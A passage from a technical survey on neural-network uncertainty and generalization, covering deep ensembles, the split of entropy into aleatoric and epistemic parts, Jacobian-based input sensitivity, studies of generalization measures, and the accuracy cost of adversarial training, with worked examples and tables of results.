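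The training loss should reward predicting the true probabilities, as cross-entropy does. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained on inputs slightly altered to raise the loss, but concluded that this step was not strictly necessary. They got worse results when they trained each network on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the random starting weights already made the networks differ enough.

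They recommended five networks as a default. On ImageNet, the misclassification rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The cross-entropy on the test images fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then 0.79. Most of the improvement came from the first five networks, while the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of networks, $M$.

Averaging also affects calibration, because the ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members. Two networks with a confidence of 0.9, one in class A and the other in class B, average to a confidence of 0.5. An ensemble is also usually more accurate than its members, so averaging tends to correct overconfidence. If the members are already well calibrated, the same two effects can make the ensemble underconfident.

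### The Bayesian interpretation

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the probability distribution over a network's weights $\theta$ given the training data $D$. The prediction for an input $x$ averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, but if the $M$ trained networks were independent draws from the posterior, the average of their predicted probabilities would approximate it. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022) use ensembles this way in *Looking at the posterior*. They add a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior (the distribution assumed for the weights before any data). They also assume that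 all solutions that training finds are equally probable.

Each training run searches for weights that fit the data well and ends at a single point, rather than drawing a sample from the posterior, so an ensemble leaves out the many nearby weights that fit almost as well. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian. In their view, Bayesian averaging assumes that one candidate model is correct and tries to identify it, whereas an ensemble combines its members into a more powerful model. Linander and colleagues cite comparisons with a sampling method that needs much more computation. In those comparisons, ensembles sometimes failed to describe the posterior accurately but often came closer to it than more elaborate approximations did.

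Ensembles also omit the uncertainty that comes from which training examples happened to be collected. All the members are trained on the same data, so they differ only because of their random initial weights and the random order of the examples. In logistic regression, for example, the training loss normally has a single minimum, so every random start leads to the same weights. The members then make identical predictions, even if there were only twenty training examples and another twenty would have given a very different boundary.

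Leaving out variation in the training data may matter less for neural networks, which have many minima. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained networks on randomly reweighted versions of the training set, using several random seeds for each version, to separate the disagreement due to the data from the disagreement due to the seeds. Across several deep learning tasks, the seeds accounted for most of the disagreement. Jain and Bates also prove that the total disagreement approaches the Bayesian value as the training set grows, but the proof assumes that only one setting of the weights produces the correct probabilities. Neural networks violate this assumption, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, so the experiments support ensembles more than the theorem does.

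### Splitting the entropy

Predictive entropy is high if every member is unsure, but also if each member is confident in a different class. To separate the two cases, write out the entropy of the average, with $p_{mc}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to class $c$:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{mc} \log \bar p_c$$

Subtracting the mean entropy of the members leaves

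$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{mc} \log \frac{p_{mc}}{\bar p_c}$$

Predictive entropy is the sum of mean member entropy and the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between each member's probabilities and the ensemble's. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so its average measures how much the members disagree. The average is also the mutual information between the class and the member, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the class from learning which member made the prediction.

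Two ensembles of two members can have the same predictive entropy for opposite reasons:

| Probability of class A from each member | Predictive entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Researchers usually interpret mean member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More training data should reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that if the correct model were known, the entropy of its prediction would be entirely due to the data. Since it is not known, researchers average this entropy over the plausible models instead. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the aleatoric-epistemic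 split standard for choosing which examples to label, withholding doubtful predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Some studies use "ensemble entropy" for the mean member entropy alone. Martin and Elster (2020), in *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*, average the entropies of five networks instead of taking the entropy of the averaged probabilities. For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, their measure would be 0.325, less than half the predictive entropy, because it leaves out the disagreement between members.

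### Why members disagree near a decision boundary

Input sensitivity is a property of one network, whereas disagreement describes how the output at a fixed input changes from one network to another. The two are related when networks have learned the same boundary in slightly different positions, because switching from one network to another then has the same effect as moving the input slightly.

Take the two-class classifier whose probability of class A is $p(r) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha r})$ at distance $r$ from the boundary. Suppose that member $m$ has its boundary displaced by $\delta_m$. Its probability is then $p(r - \delta_m)$, which for a small displacement is approximately

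$$p_m \approx p(r) - \delta_m \frac{dp}{dr}$$

The standard deviation of the members' probabilities is therefore about the slope times the standard deviation of their boundary positions.

The spread in probability also determines the disagreement. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive the approximation

$$\text{disagreement} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \frac{\text{Var}(p_c)}{\bar p_c}$$

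With two classes, the disagreement is the variance divided by $2p(1-p)$. If the boundary positions have standard deviation $s$, the variance is about $\alpha^2 p^2(1-p)^2 s^2$, so the disagreement is about $\frac{1}{2}\alpha^2 s^2\, p(1-p)$. Since the slope is $\alpha p(1-p)$, the disagreement is proportional to the slope.

For a numerical check, let $\alpha = 2$ and take two members whose boundaries lie 0.2 units to either side of zero:

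| Distance $r$ | Slope | Slope × 0.2 | Actual standard deviation of the probability | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.0196 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0014 |

On the boundary, the predictive entropy is 0.693, and disagreement among the ensemble's members accounts for only 3% of it. A single network would produce nearly all the rest, because its softmax gives probabilities near 1/2 there. A correlation between one network's sensitivity and an ensemble's predictive entropy may therefore depend little on the use of an ensemble.

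This first-order argument fails when the displacements are large compared with the width of the boundary region. For $\alpha = 10$ and the same displacements, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.50 on the boundary, but the actual value is 0.38. The argument also assumes that the members differ only in where they place the boundary. If they all place it correctly but differ slightly in steepness, their probabilities are identical on the boundary and differ most some distance away from it (at $r = 0.77$ for steepness values close to 2).

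Linander and colleagues solved a toy problem exactly, without an ensemble or an approximate posterior. The problem has two classes on a line, with unknown boundary position and transition width. Before any observations, the mutual information had a single peak near the middle of the possible boundary positions, as the displacement argument suggests. After they added one observation that conflicted with the prior, it had two peaks.

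Martin and Elster generated a sequence of images between a handwritten 4 and 9. The mean entropy of their five networks peaked in the middle of the sequence, where the classification changed. The entropy of a single network also peaked there, so the experiment is evidence for the effect of the softmax, not for disagreement among the networks near the boundary.

### Accuracy in relation to entropy and disagreement

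Linander and colleagues tested how well predictive entropy and disagreement indicate whether a prediction is correct. They trained ensembles of three kinds of network on MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (which applies the same small filters across the whole image) and a small Swin transformer (which uses attention to relate image patches). They added noise to the test images by changing as many as 27% of the pixels to pure white or black. They then plotted every test image by its entropy and disagreement, and computed the accuracy in each small region of the plot.

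How accuracy related to predictive entropy and disagreement depended on the network. On the greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the fully connected network's accuracy depended mainly on predictive entropy, while the convolutional network's accuracy depended about equally on both. The transformer's accuracy rose as disagreement fell, but predictive entropy made no clear difference among images with the same disagreement. On MNIST, the fully connected network's accuracy depended more on disagreement than it had on CIFAR-10. For the convolutional network at a fixed, moderate predictive entropy, accuracy did not consistently rise or fall as disagreement increased.

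The averages on CIFAR-10 also show how poorly entropy values transfer between designs:

| Ensemble | Test images | Accuracy | Predictive entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | clean | 45% | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| Convolutional | clean | 75% | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Transformer | clean | 65% | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Fully connected | 9% of pixels white | 41% | 1.66 | 0.10 |
| Convolutional | 9% of pixels white | 20% | 1.92 | 0.39 |
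| Transformer | 9% of pixels white | 20% | 1.12 | 0.27 |

Within each design, noise raised both uncertainty measures and lowered accuracy. Across designs, higher uncertainty can accompany higher accuracy, and accuracy can differ widely at similar entropy. The transformer had an average entropy of 1.12 on noisy images and classified 20% of them correctly, while the convolutional network had an average entropy of 1.07 on clean images and classified 75% correctly. A user who set an entropy threshold on one design and applied it to another could accept mostly wrong predictions.

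The accuracy plots are limited as evidence about single inputs because they pool images with different amounts of noise. Noisier images are both more uncertain and more often misclassified, so the plots could show a strong relationship between entropy and accuracy even if entropy did little to identify errors among equally noisy images. Linander and colleagues also do not report correlation coefficients or the number of networks in each ensemble.

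Linander and colleagues tested the combined measure by using it to choose which images to label. Starting from 20 labelled CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble repeatedly selected 50 more. Selecting the images with the lowest expected accuracy, given both entropy and disagreement, led to better classifiers than selecting by either quantity alone. However, this method estimated expected accuracy from another 10,000 labelled images, which the other two methods did not use. The researchers acknowledge that this arguably makes the comparison unfair.

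### Ensemble size and cheaper substitutes

Five networks may be enough for accuracy but too few to measure disagreement well. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that disagreement cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. The disagreement between two networks is therefore at most 0.69, while predictive entropy with ten classes can reach 2.30.

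When an ensemble makes a confident prediction, its size limits how much of the predictive entropy can come from disagreement among its members. Suppose a two-class ensemble of five members gives class A an average probability of 0.998. Disagreement is greatest when four members give A a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.99, but it still makes up only 22% of the predictive entropy. With twenty members, the maximum rises to 42%, reached when nineteen give A a probability of 1 and the last gives it 0.96. Christensen and colleagues prove that such arrangements maximize disagreement for two classes, and their simulations support the same conclusion for more classes.

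Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this range. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles of networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The share of predictive entropy due to disagreement between members fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest, and rose as members were added to the ensembles. A small share may therefore result from high confidence and a small ensemble, so it does not prove that a large network has learned its task well.

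Training even five large networks can take too much compute, so several methods imitate an ensemble with a single network. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times on the same input, switching off a random set of its units each time, and treats the outputs as the predictions of different ensemble members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that real ensembles with as many networks as there were dropout runs had lower error and cross-entropy than Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. A shallow ensemble trains several output layers on top of one shared network.

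The choice of uncertainty method may hardly matter for telling wrong predictions from right ones. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, including deep ensembles, dropout and shallow ensembles. Most had an area under the ROC curve within 0.014 of a single ordinary network's. Two methods that train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities did considerably better on this measure, but their accuracy was lower. All the networks started from the same kind of pretrained model, which may have put the deep ensemble at a disadvantage by making its members more alike.

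### Noisy data or lack of knowledge

Critics doubt that the two parts of the entropy measure what their names suggest. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) identify several inconsistencies. One is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists among the main objections. If a user considers every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible for the probability of class A, the mutual information is 0.19. If the user instead knows that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, the mutual information rises to 0.69, although the user has ruled out every value in between.

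Another objection is that the two terms that make up predictive entropy, mean member entropy and disagreement, limit each other. With two classes, their sum cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so disagreement must be zero when mean member entropy is 0.69. These measures therefore can't identify an input as both extremely noisy and poorly understood.

An alternative is to split the variance of each class separately, as *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes. For one class, this gives

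$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + \text{Var}(p_m)$$

The members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 have a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.16 is disagreement. Toure and Stephens object that the variance must be small for a class with a low average probability, even when that class represents a dangerous disease. Their measure divides the variance by the average probability, as in the approximation above, so rare classes count for more.

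Mucsányi and colleagues computed mean member entropy and disagreement, or their equivalents, for twelve methods. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.78 for every method, so they argue that the two measure nearly the same thing. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

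de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation is the wrong test. If noisy inputs really are the ones that networks know least about, two accurate measures have to be correlated. A better test is to change one source of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the disagreement. In another they gave a growing share of the training examples random labels, which should change only the mean member entropy.

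On ImageNet, with networks trained from scratch, disagreement passed both tests. Its correlation with the error rate was about 0.97 when the amount of data changed and less than 0.02 when the label noise changed. Mean member entropy followed the label noise almost perfectly, but it failed one test because its correlation with the error rate had a magnitude of 0.95 when only the amount of data changed. These are averages over whole datasets, and de Jong and colleagues caution that they do not guarantee a correct split for any single input.

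The results of Linander and colleagues also cast doubt on mean member entropy as a measure of noise in the data. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it made up 96% of the fully connected ensemble's predictive entropy. Much of it must have come from the network design rather than ambiguity in the images, because the convolutional ensemble classified 75% of the same images correctly, against 45% for the fully connected one. Disagreement between the members did not reflect this problem because they all shared the same design.

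Disagreement also becomes less reliable when the ensemble members share their starting weights. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10 and found much less disagreement than among networks trained from scratch. Disagreement also no longer passed the label-noise test, with a correlation above 0.9 instead of near zero. Toure and Stephens independently found that the split got worse when they started from pretrained networks. Low disagreement in such an ensemble may come from the shared starting weights, even if the networks haven't learned enough to classify the input.

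## Comparisons across many trained networks

An ensemble's networks all share one design, so its predictions cannot be used to tell whether another design would make fewer mistakes. To test whether sensitivity can be used for this, researchers train many different networks, compute each one's average sensitivity, and compare it with the test results. The largest such experiment found a strong relationship, but only among fully connected networks that had fitted their training sets almost perfectly. Later work on convolutional networks found that sensitivity closely followed the cross-entropy loss, but in one comparison the less sensitive networks misclassified more images.

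### Fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images cropped to the central 24 by 24 pixels. They chose each network's settings at random. Layers had between 1 and 65,536 units, and networks had between 2 and 65 layers. The networks also differed in activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies), optimiser, learning rate, batch size (the number of training images per update) and the size of the starting weights. Small networks were more likely to be included because they needed less computation.

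The main comparison included 2,160 networks with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 with at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100. Each usually stands for eight runs from different random starting weights, so at most about a tenth of the trained networks met these accuracy thresholds. Sensitivity was the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the probabilities, averaged over the test images.

On both datasets, networks with a higher average norm had a larger generalization gap. A smaller experiment with 144 combinations of width, depth and activation function supported this, and the relationship held on all four image datasets the researchers used. They show the relationship in scatter plots and call it strong, but give no correlation coefficient. They also don't show the data behind their remark that the logit norm was less predictive.

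The number of parameters would not have predicted the generalization gap well. On CIFAR-10, the network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the training set. Novak and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a large network can fit the data in many ways, some of them insensitive to the input, while a small one has to use extreme weights.

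A correlation across such varied networks could come from any of the settings that varied. Novak and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect:

| What differed | Smaller gap and lower norm | Larger gap and higher norm |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Correct | Random |
| Training images | Randomly shifted and flipped | Unaltered |
| Activation function | ReLU, which has no upper limit | HardSigmoid, which is flat at both ends |
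| Images per update | A small batch | The whole training set |

In all four comparisons, the change that reduced the gap also reduced the Jacobian norm. This is better evidence than the overall correlation, although not every pair isolates one cause. The networks that used the whole training set for each update were also trained with a different optimiser, L-BFGS.

Random labels are an extreme case. Suppose two training images with different labels lie a distance $d$ apart, and a network assigns each image its label with near certainty. The probability of one label must then rise from almost 0 to almost 1 along the line between them, so its average slope is about $1/d$. Random labels often differ between very similar images, so a network that fits them must have steep slopes. Its test accuracy is also no better than chance, because the labels are unrelated to the images. The comparison therefore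 shows that one drastic cause of error also raises sensitivity, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two networks trained on correct labels.

### Sensitivity near and away from the training data

The average norm depends on where it is measured. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and computed the norm along ellipses through three training images. The norm dropped sharply near each image. It was higher along ellipses through three different digits than along ellipses through three images of the same digit, whose mixtures look more like real digits. Along ellipses placed at random, far from any real image, the norm stayed about constant.

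The softmax could produce part of this pattern, since it is nearly flat where a network is confident. It cannot be the whole explanation, because a measure that does not involve the softmax gave the same result. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of such units is linear within any region of inputs where the same units are active. Its slope changes when a unit switches on or off. Novak and colleagues counted these switches along paths through the input space and found fewer near training images.

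However, the number of switches along a path that shifted a test image sideways in 28 steps had no general correlation with the generalization gap on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The count depends heavily on network size because a larger network has more units that can switch. Even in the paired comparisons, the count did not follow the gap when the batch size and optimiser changed.

### The effect of selecting by training accuracy

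Without the requirement of perfect training accuracy, which makes the generalization gap equal to the misclassification rate, sensitivity can be related to one and not the other. Three invented networks for a ten-class problem illustrate this:

| Network | Sensitivity | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalization gap | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 90% |
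| Partly trained | 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 40% |
| Fully trained | 2 | 100% | 55% | 45 points | 45% |

Sensitivity ranks the gaps perfectly, but the least sensitive network makes by far the most mistakes. Selection excludes networks like the first two, which are insensitive because they have learned too little. Sensitivity correlates with error among the remaining networks, but this result applies only to networks that have fitted their training data.

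Many useful networks do not reach 100% training accuracy. Few of the networks that Novak and colleagues trained on shifted and flipped images reached it on the original training images, so the researchers had to drop that requirement for this comparison. They checked instead that these networks also had higher test accuracy, so the gap between training and test accuracy did not shrink only because training accuracy fell.

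Networks with the same training accuracy can have different training losses. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, the one that generalized best had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some that generalized worse. The networks therefore probably differed in logit scale, which can distort comparisons of their sensitivity.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, reduce this problem by stopping every network at about the same training cross-entropy, 0.01. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, some networks fit the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone can predict the generalization gap. They object that Novak and colleagues looked only at correlations and did not control for such differences. They also warn that training on random labels can produce correlations that do not hold for ordinary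 networks.

### Convolutional networks

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, extended the comparison to convolutional networks, with a different measure. They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input and record how much each logit $z_k$ changes. They then average the changes over the $K$ classes and take the variance over test images and noise:

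$$S = \text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[z_k(x+\varepsilon) - z_k(x)\bigr]\right)$$

They compared $S$ with the cross-entropy loss on the test set. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks learned from only 1,000 images, since reaching zero training loss on all 50,000 would have taken too much computation. The correlations between the logarithms of $S$ and the test loss were very high:

| Networks | Correlation |
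|---|---|
| AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and a small convolutional design | 0.97 |
| Fully connected, 2 to 7 layers | 0.96 |
| Convolutional, 1 to 4 layers | 0.97 |
| Fully connected, with and without dropout or batch normalization | 0.91 |
| Convolutional, with and without dropout, batch normalization or max-pooling | 0.95 |

Dropout, batch normalization and max-pooling reduced both sensitivity and test loss. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network during training, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch. For networks that predicted Boston house prices instead of classes, the correlation between sensitivity and squared error was 0.77.

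Forouzesh and colleagues explain these results by splitting the squared error of the probabilities into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the error of the average prediction over many training runs, variance is how much individual runs' predictions vary around that average, and noise comes from wrong labels. They neglect noise and argue that bias is small when the training loss is near zero, which leaves variance as the main part of the error.

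To connect variance with sensitivity, take a ReLU network without constant terms. Its logits at input $x$ are exactly $Jx$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits, and adding noise $\varepsilon$ changes them by about $J\varepsilon$. If the weights behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, the network amplifies the input and the noise by the same factor on average. The variance of the output over different random weights is then about $S\sigma_x^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, where $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the mean squares of an input component and a noise component. After further approximations for the softmax and the cross-entropy, the test loss becomes

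$$L \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{S\,\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

This predicts a line with slope 1/2 on a log-log plot, and most of the measured points lie close to it.

The fit is not good evidence for the derivation, because the losses are too large for the approximations to hold. The derivation replaces cross-entropy with the square root of half the squared error. The squared error between two sets of probabilities is at most 2, so this replacement cannot exceed 1, but the logarithm of the loss in the plots reaches about 20. If these are natural logarithms, a value of 10 means a loss of about 22,000, whereas a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3.

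A simpler possible explanation is the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by a large number $c$ multiplies $S$ by $c^2$. It also multiplies the average loss by about $c$, because the loss on a confident mistake is roughly the gap between the largest logit and that of the correct class. On a log-log plot of loss against $S$, copies of one network with different logit scales would therefore lie along a line with slope 1/2, even though they all make the same mistakes. Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling has these effects.

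Averaging the changes over the classes also causes a problem. $S$ then measures changes in the average logit, which does not affect the prediction because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A classifier with logits $5x_1$ and $-5x_1$ has an $S$ of zero, although a small change in $x_1$ can alter its prediction. $S$ can still reflect a network's overall scale, because larger weights also make the average logit change more.

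### Logits or probabilities, loss or mistakes

For a more realistic test, Forouzesh and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks to accuracies of up to 87% on CIFAR-10. The correlations with test loss were much lower:

| Measure of sensitivity | At the logits | At the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Variance under noise | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The variance took less than a tenth of a second to compute, which was more than ten times faster than the Jacobian norm. The figure of 0.38 is hard to interpret because probabilities always sum to one, so their average change is zero and the published definition would give every network a sensitivity of zero. Either the researchers calculated sensitivity in some other way, or the value reflects rounding errors.

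Novak and colleagues found the probabilities more useful than the logits, apparently contradicting these results, but they were predicting a different quantity. They compared sensitivity with a gap in accuracy, which doesn't depend on the logit scale. Forouzesh and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy, which does, so a measure that responds strongly to the logit scale has an advantage only in their comparison. Differences between the networks may also have contributed.

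Forouzesh and colleagues also compared sensitivity with actual mistakes, using four-layer networks trained on part of MNIST. They did this before and after temperature scaling, which adjusts the logit scale of each network:

| Correlation between | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and test loss | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Test loss and misclassification rate | −0.80 | 0.14 |
| Sensitivity and misclassification rate | −0.76 | 0.09 |

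Before temperature scaling, the less sensitive networks misclassified more images, and so did the networks with lower loss. Network width may explain why these relationships were reversed, since wider networks often classify better but can also have larger logits. After scaling, sensitivity had almost no linear relationship with the misclassification rate. The comparison covers only two designs on an easy dataset, but it is the study's most direct test of $S$ against misclassification, and it does not support using $S$ to choose the most accurate network.

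### Predicting the test loss before training

Forouzesh and colleagues also claim that sensitivity can be used to compare designs before training. Across networks with random starting weights, the correlation between the logarithms of $S$ and the test loss after training was 0.98. They derive what $S$ should be at this stage for a fully connected ReLU network with $D$ inputs, $K$ outputs and $M$ hidden layers of $H$ units, if every weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

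$$S = \frac{D}{K}\left(\frac{H}{2}\right)^M\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

Each layer multiplies the variance by $H/2$, because each unit sums $H$ inputs and ReLU blocks about half the signal. According to the formula, four layers of 500 units should be about as sensitive as five layers of 165. After training, two such networks had the same measured sensitivity and test loss. Five-layer networks with fewer units per layer did better than the four-layer network, which the researchers take as evidence for building deep, narrow networks.

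The starting weights in this experiment are far larger than those developers normally use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers, so for four layers of 500 units the formula gives an $S$ of about 12 billion. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would typically change the average logit by about 110,000. The standard He method avoids this by giving the weights a variance of $2/H$. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 1, so $S$ no longer depends on the width. Forouzesh and colleagues note that their prediction works only without He or similar starting weights, and without dropout or batch normalization. The prediction therefore cannot help a developer choose the width of a network that starts from normal settings.

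### Tests of many generalization measures

Jiang and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, using over 10,000 convolutional networks to study more than 40 measures that might predict the generalization gap. The main analysis used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width, learning rate and dropout.

They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that a measure ranks correctly minus the share that it ranks incorrectly. A measure can score well on this without being informative about most settings. For example, one that perfectly identified depth but was random otherwise would score 0.36. They therefore also computed the correlation separately among networks that differed in one setting only, and averaged the results over all seven settings. On this controlled score, the depth measure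 gets only 0.11. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Overall correlation | Controlled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Cross-entropy on the training set | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Inverse of the logit margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |

None of the main results concerns input sensitivity. Sharpness, the most successful measure in the table, is how easily a small change in the *weights* raises the training error. Networks with more uncertain predictions (higher output entropy) tended to have a slightly smaller generalization gap, although within a single network, more uncertain predictions are usually wrong more often.

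The spectral bound is the closest of these measures to input sensitivity. It depends mainly on the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which limits how much a ReLU network can amplify an input change. Networks with a higher bound had smaller gaps, especially when only depth varied. But this limit can be far above the actual sensitivity. Suppose one layer multiplies two inputs by 3 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. The product of the largest singular values is 9, but together the layers multiply both inputs by only 0.3. The failure of the spectral bound is therefore weak evidence against the Jacobian norm.

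Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that even averages over controlled comparisons can hide a measure's failures. They trained about 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared pairs of configurations that differed in one setting. For each pair and each of 24 measures, they used many combinations of random seeds to calculate how often the measure wrongly predicted which network would have the larger generalization gap (random guessing would be wrong half the time).

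Every measure was always wrong for at least one pair. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but changes in depth caused failures for every measure. Width was difficult to test because the gap hardly changed with it. Only 328 of 4,000 pairs that differed in width had differences large enough to analyse.

These 24 measures use the weights, the margins on training images and the number of parameters. The Jacobian norm is again not among them. Novak and colleagues found encouraging results for the norm in paired comparisons, but their pairs did not isolate width or depth, and they did not report how often the norm ranked a pair wrongly. These studies do not show whether the norm would pass the stricter test.

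Measures closer to input sensitivity have done well elsewhere. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) measured how far training examples were from the decision boundary at several layers. These distances correlated very strongly with the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they had to be normalised so that they did not depend on scale. The 2019 study criticises this experiment because depth did not vary and the networks could have very different training errors.

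In 2020, the NeurIPS conference held a competition to predict how well a trained network generalizes, given the network and its training data. The runner-up, *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization metric* (2021), measured how much a network's output changed when the researchers altered the input images. This is a form of input sensitivity, with larger and more realistic changes than local sensitivity measures use.

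*On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) compared image classifiers by how they respond to changes such as rotation. The score for an image is zero if the predicted class changes. Otherwise it is the square root of the product of the network's confidences before and after the change, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give about 0.85. Networks with a higher average score tended to be more accurate, both on ordinary test images and on images from other sources. Because the score rises with both stability and confidence, the result does not establish how much of the correlation comes from stability alone.

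### Networks trained to resist adversarial changes

If low sensitivity made networks accurate, training them to be less sensitive should reduce their errors. Adversarial training is a direct way to try this. At each step, an attack algorithm alters the training images within a small limit so as to raise the loss as much as possible, and the network then learns from the altered images. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared this with ordinary training for the same design on CIFAR-10. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255:

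| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to the attack, but it misclassified 12.7% of ordinary images, compared with 4.8% without adversarial training. Novak and colleagues measured average sensitivity, whereas adversarial training reduces worst-case sensitivity, so this result does not strictly contradict the correlation they found. But a developer cannot assume that the less sensitive of two networks is more accurate when their training methods differ.

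Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that it is unavoidable in one artificial two-class problem. One feature of the input indicates the correct class 95% of the time and is too large for an attacker to reverse. Many other features are weak individually but together indicate the class almost perfectly. An attacker who can shift each weak feature slightly can make the weak features of class A look exactly like those of class B.

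A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better, it has to rely on the weak features. If its accuracy is 99% on each class, it labels at most 1% of class B inputs as A. The strong feature points to A in 5% of class B inputs, so the classifier can label at most a fifth of these as A. An attacked class A input usually looks like them, with a strong feature that points to A and weak features that point to B. In the full calculation, accuracy under attack is at most 0.95/0.05 × 1%, or 19%.

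Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that common image datasets do not have this structure. In those they examined, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, images from different classes were more than twice as far apart as the attacks could move them. A classifier could therefore classify all of these images correctly and keep the same predictions under every permitted change. They attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods, which produce networks that either are not smooth enough or do not generalize well enough to new images. They prove that such a classifier exists for the images in the datasets, but not that a network could learn it from a limited training set.

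## Single inputs ranked by the network's derivative

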